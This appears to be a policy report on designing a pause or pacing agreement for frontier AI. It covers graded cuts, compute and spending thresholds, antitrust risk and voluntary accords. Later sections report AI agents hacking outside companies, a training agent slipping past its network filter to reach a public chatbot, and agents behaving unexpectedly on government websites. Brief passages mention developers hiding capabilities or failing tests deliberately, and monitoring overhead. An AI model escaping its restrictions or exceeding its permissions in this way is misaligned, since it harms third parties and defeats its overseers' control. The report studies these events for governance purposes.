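| Graded, all accept | 64 | 12, 15, 9 | None |
| Graded, follower refuses | 49 | 12, 30, 9 | 30 |

The mild offer removes the fewest units, but it ties for first if the designer counts only the largest effort left outside the pause. If the follower refuses the graded offer, the other cuts still remove 49 units, but the result is hardly safer than under the strict offer.

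The mild offer lets the leader keep 42 units of research, while the strict offer leaves the follower with only 30. On the first day, the mild offer is therefore safer than the strict one only if a unit of research outside the rules is more than 1.4 times as dangerous as a unit inside. That is plausible if members must admit inspectors and stop at warning signs, but nobody has measured it.

The comparison soon gets worse for the strict offer, because the follower's compute has no limit. If the follower doubled its research compute every year, it would pass 42 units in about six months. It could reach 42 immediately by renting 12 of the 48 units that the leader had given up. A strict offer that the follower refuses would therefore need at least a ban on such rentals.

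Nordhaus warns that his results might not hold if climate damage had a catastrophic threshold. Several combinations of cuts could keep the world below it, and an agreement that survived one country's departure might not survive several countries entering and leaving. An AI pause could be even harder to maintain if one developer's refusal is enough to defeat it. The designer should therefore use concessions to recruit developers that could become the fastest, and worry less about how many others sign.

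### The case against graded terms

Graded terms are more work to negotiate and check. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a uniform agreement wastes incentives because it offers every state the same deal, however hard it is for that state to comply. They add that tailored agreements avoid this waste but require much more negotiation. In a pause, auditors would also have to decide who qualifies for which terms, and companies would have reason to reorganize to get the lighter ones.

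Nordhaus's more basic objection is that separate targets invite endless bargaining. Suppose three regions share a gain of 300, starting with 100 each, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. He thinks the separate emissions targets in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, created this problem, and he prefers a single carbon price with an exception for poor countries.

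Gilligan's graded treaty avoids the problem because states must accept each offer whole or wait for the next one. A designer who wants graded terms should use the same procedure and present the terms as one package, so that a majority cannot reopen them at one member's expense.

Parties may also resent unequal duties even when they would gain from signing. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro, 2014) opens with two conflicting ideas of fairness. A 1970 declaration on international law gives states "equal rights and duties", while a later text on climate policy calls for developed countries to lead in making deep cuts. AI companies could have the same argument. A leading company with strong safeguards may ask why it should cut by 80% when a careless competitor behind it cuts by 50%.

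The most serious problem is that graded terms reward reluctance. If all five states in Gilligan's example are equally willing, every state except the proposer cuts its pollution by 75%. If one state instead prefers to pollute twice as much, it cuts by only a third. States in his model know each other's true preferences, so bluffing is useless. But a real company can exaggerate what a pause would cost it, or threaten to refuse terms it would accept.

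A company can also expand before the talks. If the follower in the three-group example grew from 30 to 40 units first, a 50% cut would leave it with 20 instead of 15. Measuring cuts from a date before the talks began would remove that incentive. The designer can base each company's terms on things an auditor can check, such as its research compute, rather than on how loudly it objects. This will sometimes give a company more than it needs or lose one that truthfully said it would leave, but that is probably better than encouraging every company to threaten a walkout.

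### Starting lenient and tightening later

If governments and companies will not agree to strict terms, a designer could start with mild ones. World trade rules developed roughly this way. Under the original trade agreement, the GATT, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed to lower trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which approves retaliation almost automatically. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper agreement would have been impossible without the stronger enforcement.

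A pause could also start with a few committed members and add others later. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, show that a small coalition can grow large. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups make shallower first agreements because their members want different things, but do not expect this tradeoff in follow-up agreements. Starting small suits a pause only if the developers left out at first are too far behind to overtake the members.

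If a pause starts with lenient terms, the stricter stage may never come. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett (2015) asked whether 195 states had adopted the Paris climate agreement only because it required very little of them. Kyoto is a worse precedent. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considered its limits too generous, but thought that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. When Nordhaus started his model with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

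In the three-group example, suppose a two-year pacing agreement starts with the 30% cut for everyone and moves to the graded cuts after six months. It removes 55.5 units on average, or 30 if the graded cuts never come. The strict offer that only the leader accepts removes 48 throughout. By this measure, the lenient start is better only if the chance of moving to the graded cuts is at least 71%. A designer who cares more about keeping the follower inside the rules could accept a lower chance.

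Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders keep trade penalties low because they expect to want to break the rules when an important industry demands protection. A president facing an election would have a similar reason to favor weak penalties for restarting AI development.

It is therefore safer to put the heavier penalties into the first agreement and to make the tightening automatic, tied to dates or triggers, unless members act together to stop it. But parties will then judge the whole schedule before they sign, and a follower that would refuse a 50% cut today may also refuse one that starts in six months. The lenient start will mainly win over parties that need time to adjust or that doubt the triggers will ever be met.

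## Setting different duties for large and small developers

Cuts of 80% for leaders, 50% for followers and 10% for small developers seem simple if everyone agrees which group each developer belongs in. A law has to define the groups so that an auditor can check who is in each one and a company can't easily move between them.

One way to set duties is to compare the length of the pause with the time each developer would need to build a model more capable than today's best. Developers that could do so soon have to pause, those that could do so later but before the pause ends should report what they are doing, and everyone else can be exempt. The group that has to pause is small. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten US firms that produce frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A law could list them by name, but the list would go out of date and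 companies would lobby to stay off it.

### Where current laws draw the line

Three laws already treat large developers differently from small ones. They regulate safety practices, such as testing and incident reporting, but none imposes a pause.

| Law | Who falls under it | Who has extra duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
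| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU allows exceptions to its line. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a model below it that is unusually capable or widely used.

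In New York, every frontier developer must publish reports on its models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must also register and publish a safety framework. Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A similar law, SB 315, takes effect in Illinois in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

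Lawmakers chose the current lines for duties that cost a large company very little. If a pause began at the same line, a company that crossed it could lose most of its research, so companies would try much harder to stay below it. New York may still try something close to reusing these lines for a pause. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit companies' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

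### Compute, revenue, spending or capability

Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, but many startups can now afford a run of 10^25 operations. It would take about 7 million hours on an H100 chip, which comes to $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, which quite a few startups can also afford.

A revenue test protects most of those startups, and accountants already check revenue. But it misses well-funded companies with nothing to sell. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a research company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product. It could have trained a frontier model without becoming a "large" developer under California's law.

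A criterion based on AI research and development spending would cover such a company, and would also count the experiments that come before the final training run. Auditors would have to value chips at market prices, because a cloud company could otherwise understate its spending by renting chips to its own AI lab for almost nothing. The criterion's weakness is that it makes a wasteful company look more dangerous than an efficient one.

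Measured capability is closest to what people are worried about. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, because they reward companies for making their models safer. But nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists, and developers can hide what it can do.

| Criterion | When regulators know it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Developers with better methods, or that copy stronger models |
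| Revenue | Up to a year late | Rich companies without products |
| Research spending | Each quarter, with audits | Unusually efficient developers |
| Measured capability | After training | Developers that hide what a model can do |

Research spending seems to be the best main criterion for a pause. The pause should also include a capability test for the few developers that build more capable models than their budgets suggest.

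### How developers end up on the wrong side

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. AI systems now do part of the research, so the halving time may be shorter.

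As chips get cheaper, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold while remaining far behind the leaders. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. If regulators instead counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they would catch about 14 to 16 a year. A threshold that moves with the frontier keeps the number of regulated models small, but it also raises the amount of compute everyone else may use.

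Small developers can also copy a larger model's abilities by training on its answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large reasoning model, R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had started from an open model whose training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations (six per parameter for each of 18 trillion words or word fragments). Training on R1's answers added very little computation, so the total stayed well below even the EU's threshold.

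Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by splitting the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an independent lab uses another 6 × 10^25 to improve it. Neither reaches 10^26, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 in total. California's law counts the compute used for later modifications together with the original training run. Both states also count the revenue of affiliated companies together. A contract to share research methods is harder to catch because the partners don't exchange any compute. A law based on spending would have to treat such partners as one developer.

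Finally, companies can stop growing to stay below a threshold. France has long had many labor rules that begin at 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and to draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated that these rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates rely on a model of how firms would have grown without the rules. French government statisticians found a much smaller drop in the number of firms at 50 employees in payroll records than in the figures firms declared for tax, so some companies that declared 49 employees had probably miscounted their staff.

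AI developers are likely to respond in both ways, by staying small and by misreporting their size. If a burden similar to a 2.3% tax is enough to keep some French firms small, an 80% cut in research would have a far stronger effect. Developers can also misstate their compute more easily than a factory owner can hide a worker.

### Is pacing a way to suppress competitors?

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, turns regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of this for more than a year. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). In March 2026 he said it wanted to make companies get Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips (MRC Free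 Speech America, 2026).

When Amodei called for pacing in September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for anything in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approvals, to discipline AI companies.

Giving every developer the same duties would burden small companies more than large ones. If audits and security cost each developer $30 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 0.3% of a $10 billion research budget but half of a $60 million one.

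Amodei answers that the burden would fall on companies like his own. In an August post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help small ones. In the fuller text, archived by the newsletter The Code, he compares fair institutions to courts, which he says can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Lawfare also notes that he often asks lawmakers to spare companies that are not at the frontier.

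That answer works for California and New York, where the revenue test keeps almost every startup out of the upper tier. It works less well for a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Sacks conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he warned that the draft's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point, since a training run of that size costs about $14 million. On this bill, the two men seem to disagree more about where to set the threshold than about the principle.

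Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests were a motive for it. Six weeks later Amodei asked for stronger measures, including a government power to block training runs inside a company.

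Both complaints could be true, since a bill can cover too many developers and still require too little of the largest. To address both, a designer should raise the threshold for coverage and tighten the duties of developers above it.

Raising the threshold doesn't answer another version of the charge. A leading company could gain from a freeze even if small developers were entirely exempt, because large rivals such as Meta would have to stop behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

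### Exempt developers that catch up, and followers that can't

An exemption is safe only if the exempt developers are too far behind to reach the frontier before the pause ends. The eight-month halving gives a rough idea of how far that is. Suppose an exempt developer also doubles its compute every year. Its effective compute then doubles 2.5 times a year, and this is how large it must be at the start to match today's best model by the end:

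| Length of the pause | Starting compute, compared with what the best model took |
|---|---|
| Six months | 42% |
| One year | 18% |
| Two years | 3% |

Regulators can ignore almost every developer outside the leading group during a six-month pause, but a two-year pause gives developers a thirtieth the size of the leader time to catch up, so they need to report too. Smaller developers could catch up considerably sooner by copying the leader. The reporting threshold should therefore start lower for a longer pause, and regulators should lower it again if they extend the pause.

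Followers have the opposite worry, that a pause would hold them at their current level while the leader used its idle research chips to sell its better model to more customers. A pause could let followers continue until they catch up, much as the leader waits for its rival in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. But the leader would then lose the lead it was supposed to keep, and might refuse to sign. The leader may also have foreign followers. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat American frontier models on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and Sacks used the result to argue against regulation.

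Graded cuts are a middle course, provided the leader keeps more research than the follower.

### A scheme with three tiers

In a hypothetical two-year pacing agreement, the leading developer spends $10 billion a year on capability research. All the numbers in this example are invented. Auditors would use actual spending from the year before talks began.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
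|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Developers spending less than $300 million | A free capability test before releasing a strong model |
| Reporting | $300 million to $1 billion | Quarterly spending figures; tests of every new model; notice of large training runs |
| Restricted | Over $1 billion, or any developer whose model reaches the capability trigger | A limit on capability research; embedded evaluators; strong security |

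The $300 million line is 3% of the leader's spending, which matches the two-year row above if spending and compute are roughly proportional.

The obvious limit for the restricted tier would be an 80% cut in capability research. An alternative, similar to income tax brackets, would let each company keep its first $1 billion of capability research and 20% of anything above that.

| Company | Spending before | After an 80% cut | With brackets |
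|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Follower | $4 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Third company | $1.1 billion | $0.22 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Fourth company, below the line | $0.99 billion | $0.99 billion | $0.99 billion |

Under the flat cut, the fourth company ends up doing more research than the follower. The third company would benefit from reducing its spending to $0.99 billion before the baseline year, or from splitting in two. Under the brackets it has no reason to do either, because it would lose only part of its spending above the line.

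The brackets remove $9.7 billion of research, less than the $11.3 billion that the flat cut removes if the third company shrinks to avoid it. Letting companies keep 5% of their budgets above the first billion, instead of 20%, would raise the amount removed to $11.5 billion. But the leader's budget would then fall from 2.5 times the follower's to only 1.3 times. With the 20% rate it falls to 1.75 times, which the leader may accept more readily, and the follower still sees the gap close a little.

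A full pause can't use brackets, so duties would again jump at $1 billion. The only way to soften the jump would be to give a company that grows past the line time to wind down its capability research, for example by a quarter every three months.

The capability trigger covers developers that nobody expected to build such a capable model. Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up AI training gave an average of 52x in April 2026. If the trigger were 30x on that test, a startup spending $60 million a year would enter the restricted tier by building a model that reached 40x. A real trigger should combine several confidential tests.

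An allowance of $1 billion wouldn't restrain this company. If it got that far on $60 million, it could overtake the leader with about 17 times as much. The rule should therefore hold its spending on capability research at $60 million until evaluators are satisfied with its safeguards, though the leader would still be treated more strictly.

Evaluators and security at $30 million a year could bankrupt a startup. A public fund could pay the whole bill for the first six months, two-thirds for the next six and a third for the six after that. The startup's own costs would rise from nothing to $10 million a year, then $20 million, then $30 million. A company that grows past $1 billion could have the same terms, although it needs them less. The spending freeze and the security rules must still apply from the first day, because the model is already dangerous then. The subsidy also gives a small developer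 less reason to avoid testing its model or to make the model fail tests deliberately.

Companies near a threshold should not move between tiers every few months. Since 2020, France has applied many of its size rules only to firms that have been over the threshold for five years in a row. Five years would be far too long in AI, but the agreement could require two consecutive quarters above $1 billion to enter the restricted tier and a full year below it to leave. A developer that hits the capability trigger should enter the tier immediately.

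### Open-weight models

Some small developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and many more build on weights that others have published. David Sacks named two American companies, Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, that started from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. He said treating such models as tainted by alleged theft would put a "dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). In August he warned that voluntary safety standards and testing could become mandatory rules that disadvantage open models (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)).

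The EU lets developers of open models skip part of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. California applies the same thresholds to open and closed models.

A pause needs separate rules for publishing a model and for building on one. Anyone, including a leading company, could publish weights below the capability trigger, but no developer of any size could publish weights above it. The limit would apply to everyone because users can remove an open model's safeguards and continue its training, and no regulator can recall the copies if the test results turn out to be wrong. This would hurt developers whose whole business is open models, who would have to keep their best work private until the agreement ended.

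Companies that build on open weights should count only their own spending. If all of the original model's compute also counted, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting a very large model would become a frontier developer. But ignoring that compute entirely would again let developers avoid the duties by splitting a training run in two. The European Commission's guidelines offer a sensible compromise, which is to treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original's training compute. A startup that uses 10^23 operations to adapt a model trained with 10^26 stays exempt, but the lab that doubled the compute of a 6 × 10^25 model does not.

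These duties don't bind foreign developers outside the agreement. If one of them publishes a model that scores 35x, holding American startups to 30x achieves little, because anyone can download the better model. The startups' trigger would have to rise above 35x, and rise again with each stronger release. The leaders' limits could stay the same, since they depend on research spending, not on which models are available to download.

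## Getting frontier companies to slow down together before there is a law

Only a law could impose the three-tier scheme on a company that doesn't want it, and Congress has not passed one. Until it does, the leading companies will slow down only if they choose to, separately or together.

### A pause that starts when one model fails a test

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a conditional pause that companies could run themselves. It has five steps:

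1. The developer or an outside auditor tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
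4. The developer contains the failed model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step makes the second easier for a company to take. A company that stops alone falls further behind its rivals every day, so it is tempted to explain away a bad test result. If its rivals have to stop too, it loses less by being honest about the result. The rivals also have a reason to share their safety methods, because another company's failure would halt their own work.

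But a company could abuse this power over its rivals. One that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead might hold the others back by faking a failed test. Alaga and Schuett would rely on transparent tests and whistleblowers to prevent this.

The proposal doesn't define a "similar" model. If it means any model that is about as capable, one failure stops all frontier development. If it means a model with the same design and training data, every rival will find a difference that exempts its own model. The proposal also doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail. In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that is easy to agree on when nobody has defined "sufficiently".

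### Who would make the other companies stop

Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who alerts the other developers | Who checks that they stop | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The developer, by publishing its results | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, who can claim penalties | The developers together |
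| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator, who can impose fines | The regulator |

Public pressure needs no negotiation, but it works only on what the public can see. A company could keep supplying a dangerous model to one large client under a confidential contract, and outsiders might not notice.

A contract would add financial penalties, but companies have little reason to enforce them against each other. The company that sues pays for the lawsuit and may have to disclose its own records in court, while all the others share the benefit. It might also decide not to sue in the hope that the others will be lenient if it ever breaks the agreement itself.

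Suppose the contract sets the penalty for cheating at 10% of a company's annual revenue. For Anthropic that would be about $6.8 billion at its third-quarter rate. If a rival has a one-in-four chance of finding the breach and suing successfully, the expected penalty is $1.7 billion, or about nine days' revenue. A company that expected to gain more than that from a secret head start would cheat.

An industry body might be a better enforcer, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Forum make pausing a condition of membership. Members would report failed tests to the Forum and stop work when it told them to. The Forum doesn't compete with its members, so it has less reason than a rival to overlook a breach, and it can suspend or expel a member without going to court.

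Expulsion from the Forum only hurts a company if membership is valuable. The Forum could make it more valuable by giving members early warnings of attacks or access to good safety tests. But the Forum depends on its members for money, so it might hesitate to expel a large one. Cloud providers could impose a much harsher penalty by refusing to rent chips to a company that breaks a pause.

Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor is the best version of a coordinated pause that companies might realistically accept. The auditor would give every company the same tests and could pass on a warning without rivals having to talk to each other. But auditing is profitable, so other auditors would appear and companies could choose the most lenient. A client that lost billions in a pause would probably also sue the auditor that ordered it. If a failure reported by any one of several auditors stopped every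 company, the strictest auditor would in effect set the rule for the industry, and companies would try to keep that auditor out.

A legal duty would probably get the highest compliance, and Alaga and Schuett want one eventually. They accept that it would take time.

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has drastically sped up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He writes that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it.

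His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, standards and limits agreed between companies, and agreements with authoritarian states. A company can take only the first without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic has committed to doing so.

The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, Anthropic's evaluators will have no legal powers and will be there at the company's invitation. Their main power is the right to publish what they find, which is among the terms Anthropic offered (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

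OpenAI promised to match the commitment within a day. If the same evaluators worked at both companies, they could become something like the shared auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organization that could do this, ARC Evals. It is now called METR, and Amodei names it as a possible embedded evaluator. But neither company has promised to stop work when evaluators report a danger, whether at that company or at the other.

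### When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

Amodei thinks some of the coordination in his second step needs government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety legally. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

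On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they ask for triple damages and a court order against the agreement. The plaintiffs, who have no leaked documents, argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

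Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between rivals under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits and harms to competition. But they need little further inquiry to condemn a bare agreement to fix prices or limit output. A cap on research or a joint delay of new models could look like a limit on output.

Companies that agree to slow down for safety reasons may not be able to use those reasons as an antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this ruling may stop agencies and courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition.

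Most of the experts the Chamber asked opposed an exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the agencies that enforce it. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without one.

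Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure them about the government but would not stop customers from suing. Only Congress could remove that risk, either by exempting the companies' agreement or by imposing the limit itself, which would make an agreement unnecessary. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

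The ratings below are judgments about US law, and courts have not yet tested them on AI companies.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company announces its own rule for stopping, without talks | Low | Little needed |
| Companies warn each other about attacks and failed tests | Low to moderate | A business review letter or the Banks-Schiff bill |
| Companies write common safety tests | Moderate | A business review letter |
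| Companies agree to cap research or delay releases | High | An exemption, or a law that sets the limit |
| Companies and cloud providers cut off a developer that refuses to join | High | The same |

Altman and Amodei could therefore both be right. Companies can start on common tests and warnings now, as Altman wants, but the limits on progress Amodei has in mind are much riskier without government involvement. Coordination is no easier in the European Union. It stopped granting individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, and its only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin notes.

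If a commitment takes effect only once named rivals sign the same text, no company has to stop first, but the text is also almost the clearest evidence of an agreement that an antitrust plaintiff could have. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company sign separately with a third party instead, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Even that may not be enough, because US courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement if each company signs knowing that the others will.

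### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

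- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

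None of the four layers slows development, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord also demands little that is new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of its practices. The accord is shallow by the test that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, which is how far members must depart from what they would have done anyway. That helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang, who both oppose a coordinated slowdown, could sign it alongside Amodei. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

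The accord could still help in designing a pause. All six companies have accepted outside auditors in principle and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could produce the common tests that a coordinated pause needs. But a voluntary accord does not suspend the Sherman Act, even one signed by a president, so the companies would be unwise to use the meetings to negotiate limits on how fast they develop AI.

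### What OpenAI gave up alone

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and then held back a finished model.

The first halt began after the July hacks, when OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, it decided that a coming model, Astra, might have cyberattack skills at the "critical" level of its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error using rewards) on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was doing smaller training runs in the meantime.

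The second halt followed a smaller failure. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the pause on 25 September, the same day it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. The pause ended on 1 October.

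On 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

| | First pause | Second pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
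|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents hacked outside companies; Astra might have critical cyberattack skills | An agent got past its network restrictions | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | A planned release |
| How long | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | About six days, from 25 September to 1 October | A later version came out in November |
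| What continued | Smaller training runs | ChatGPT and paid access for developers | Sales of existing models |

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. The company's adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day. If half of that went on research, and the second pause made all of that research spending useless for six days, OpenAI would have wasted about $680 million. This is a rough upper limit, and it equals about 0.05% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued the company in November.

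The actual waste was probably smaller than the ceiling, since some research continued and OpenAI could use spare chips elsewhere. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The ceiling excludes any competitive advantage OpenAI lost to rivals, which nobody has measured.

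The new monitoring may slow OpenAI down more than the pauses did, because it is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to reduce that work by about 17% to run the monitoring. OpenAI accepted this burden on its own, though it is much smaller than the 80% cut in research that a strict pacing rule might require.

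### Why OpenAI stopped and its rivals did not

Visible incidents seem to have mattered most. Each pause followed an escape by OpenAI's agents, and the first escape harmed other companies. Warnings alone had much less effect. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. OpenAI's safety framework may also have contributed, since the finding about Astra's skills led to stricter monitoring.

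Concern for reputation led companies to copy easy promises faster than difficult ones. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, but Anthropic did not copy OpenAI's first pause. Days before OpenAI announced that pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough to make a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI had a serious failure that everyone knew about and its closest rival carried on, which made this close to a real trial of the third step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

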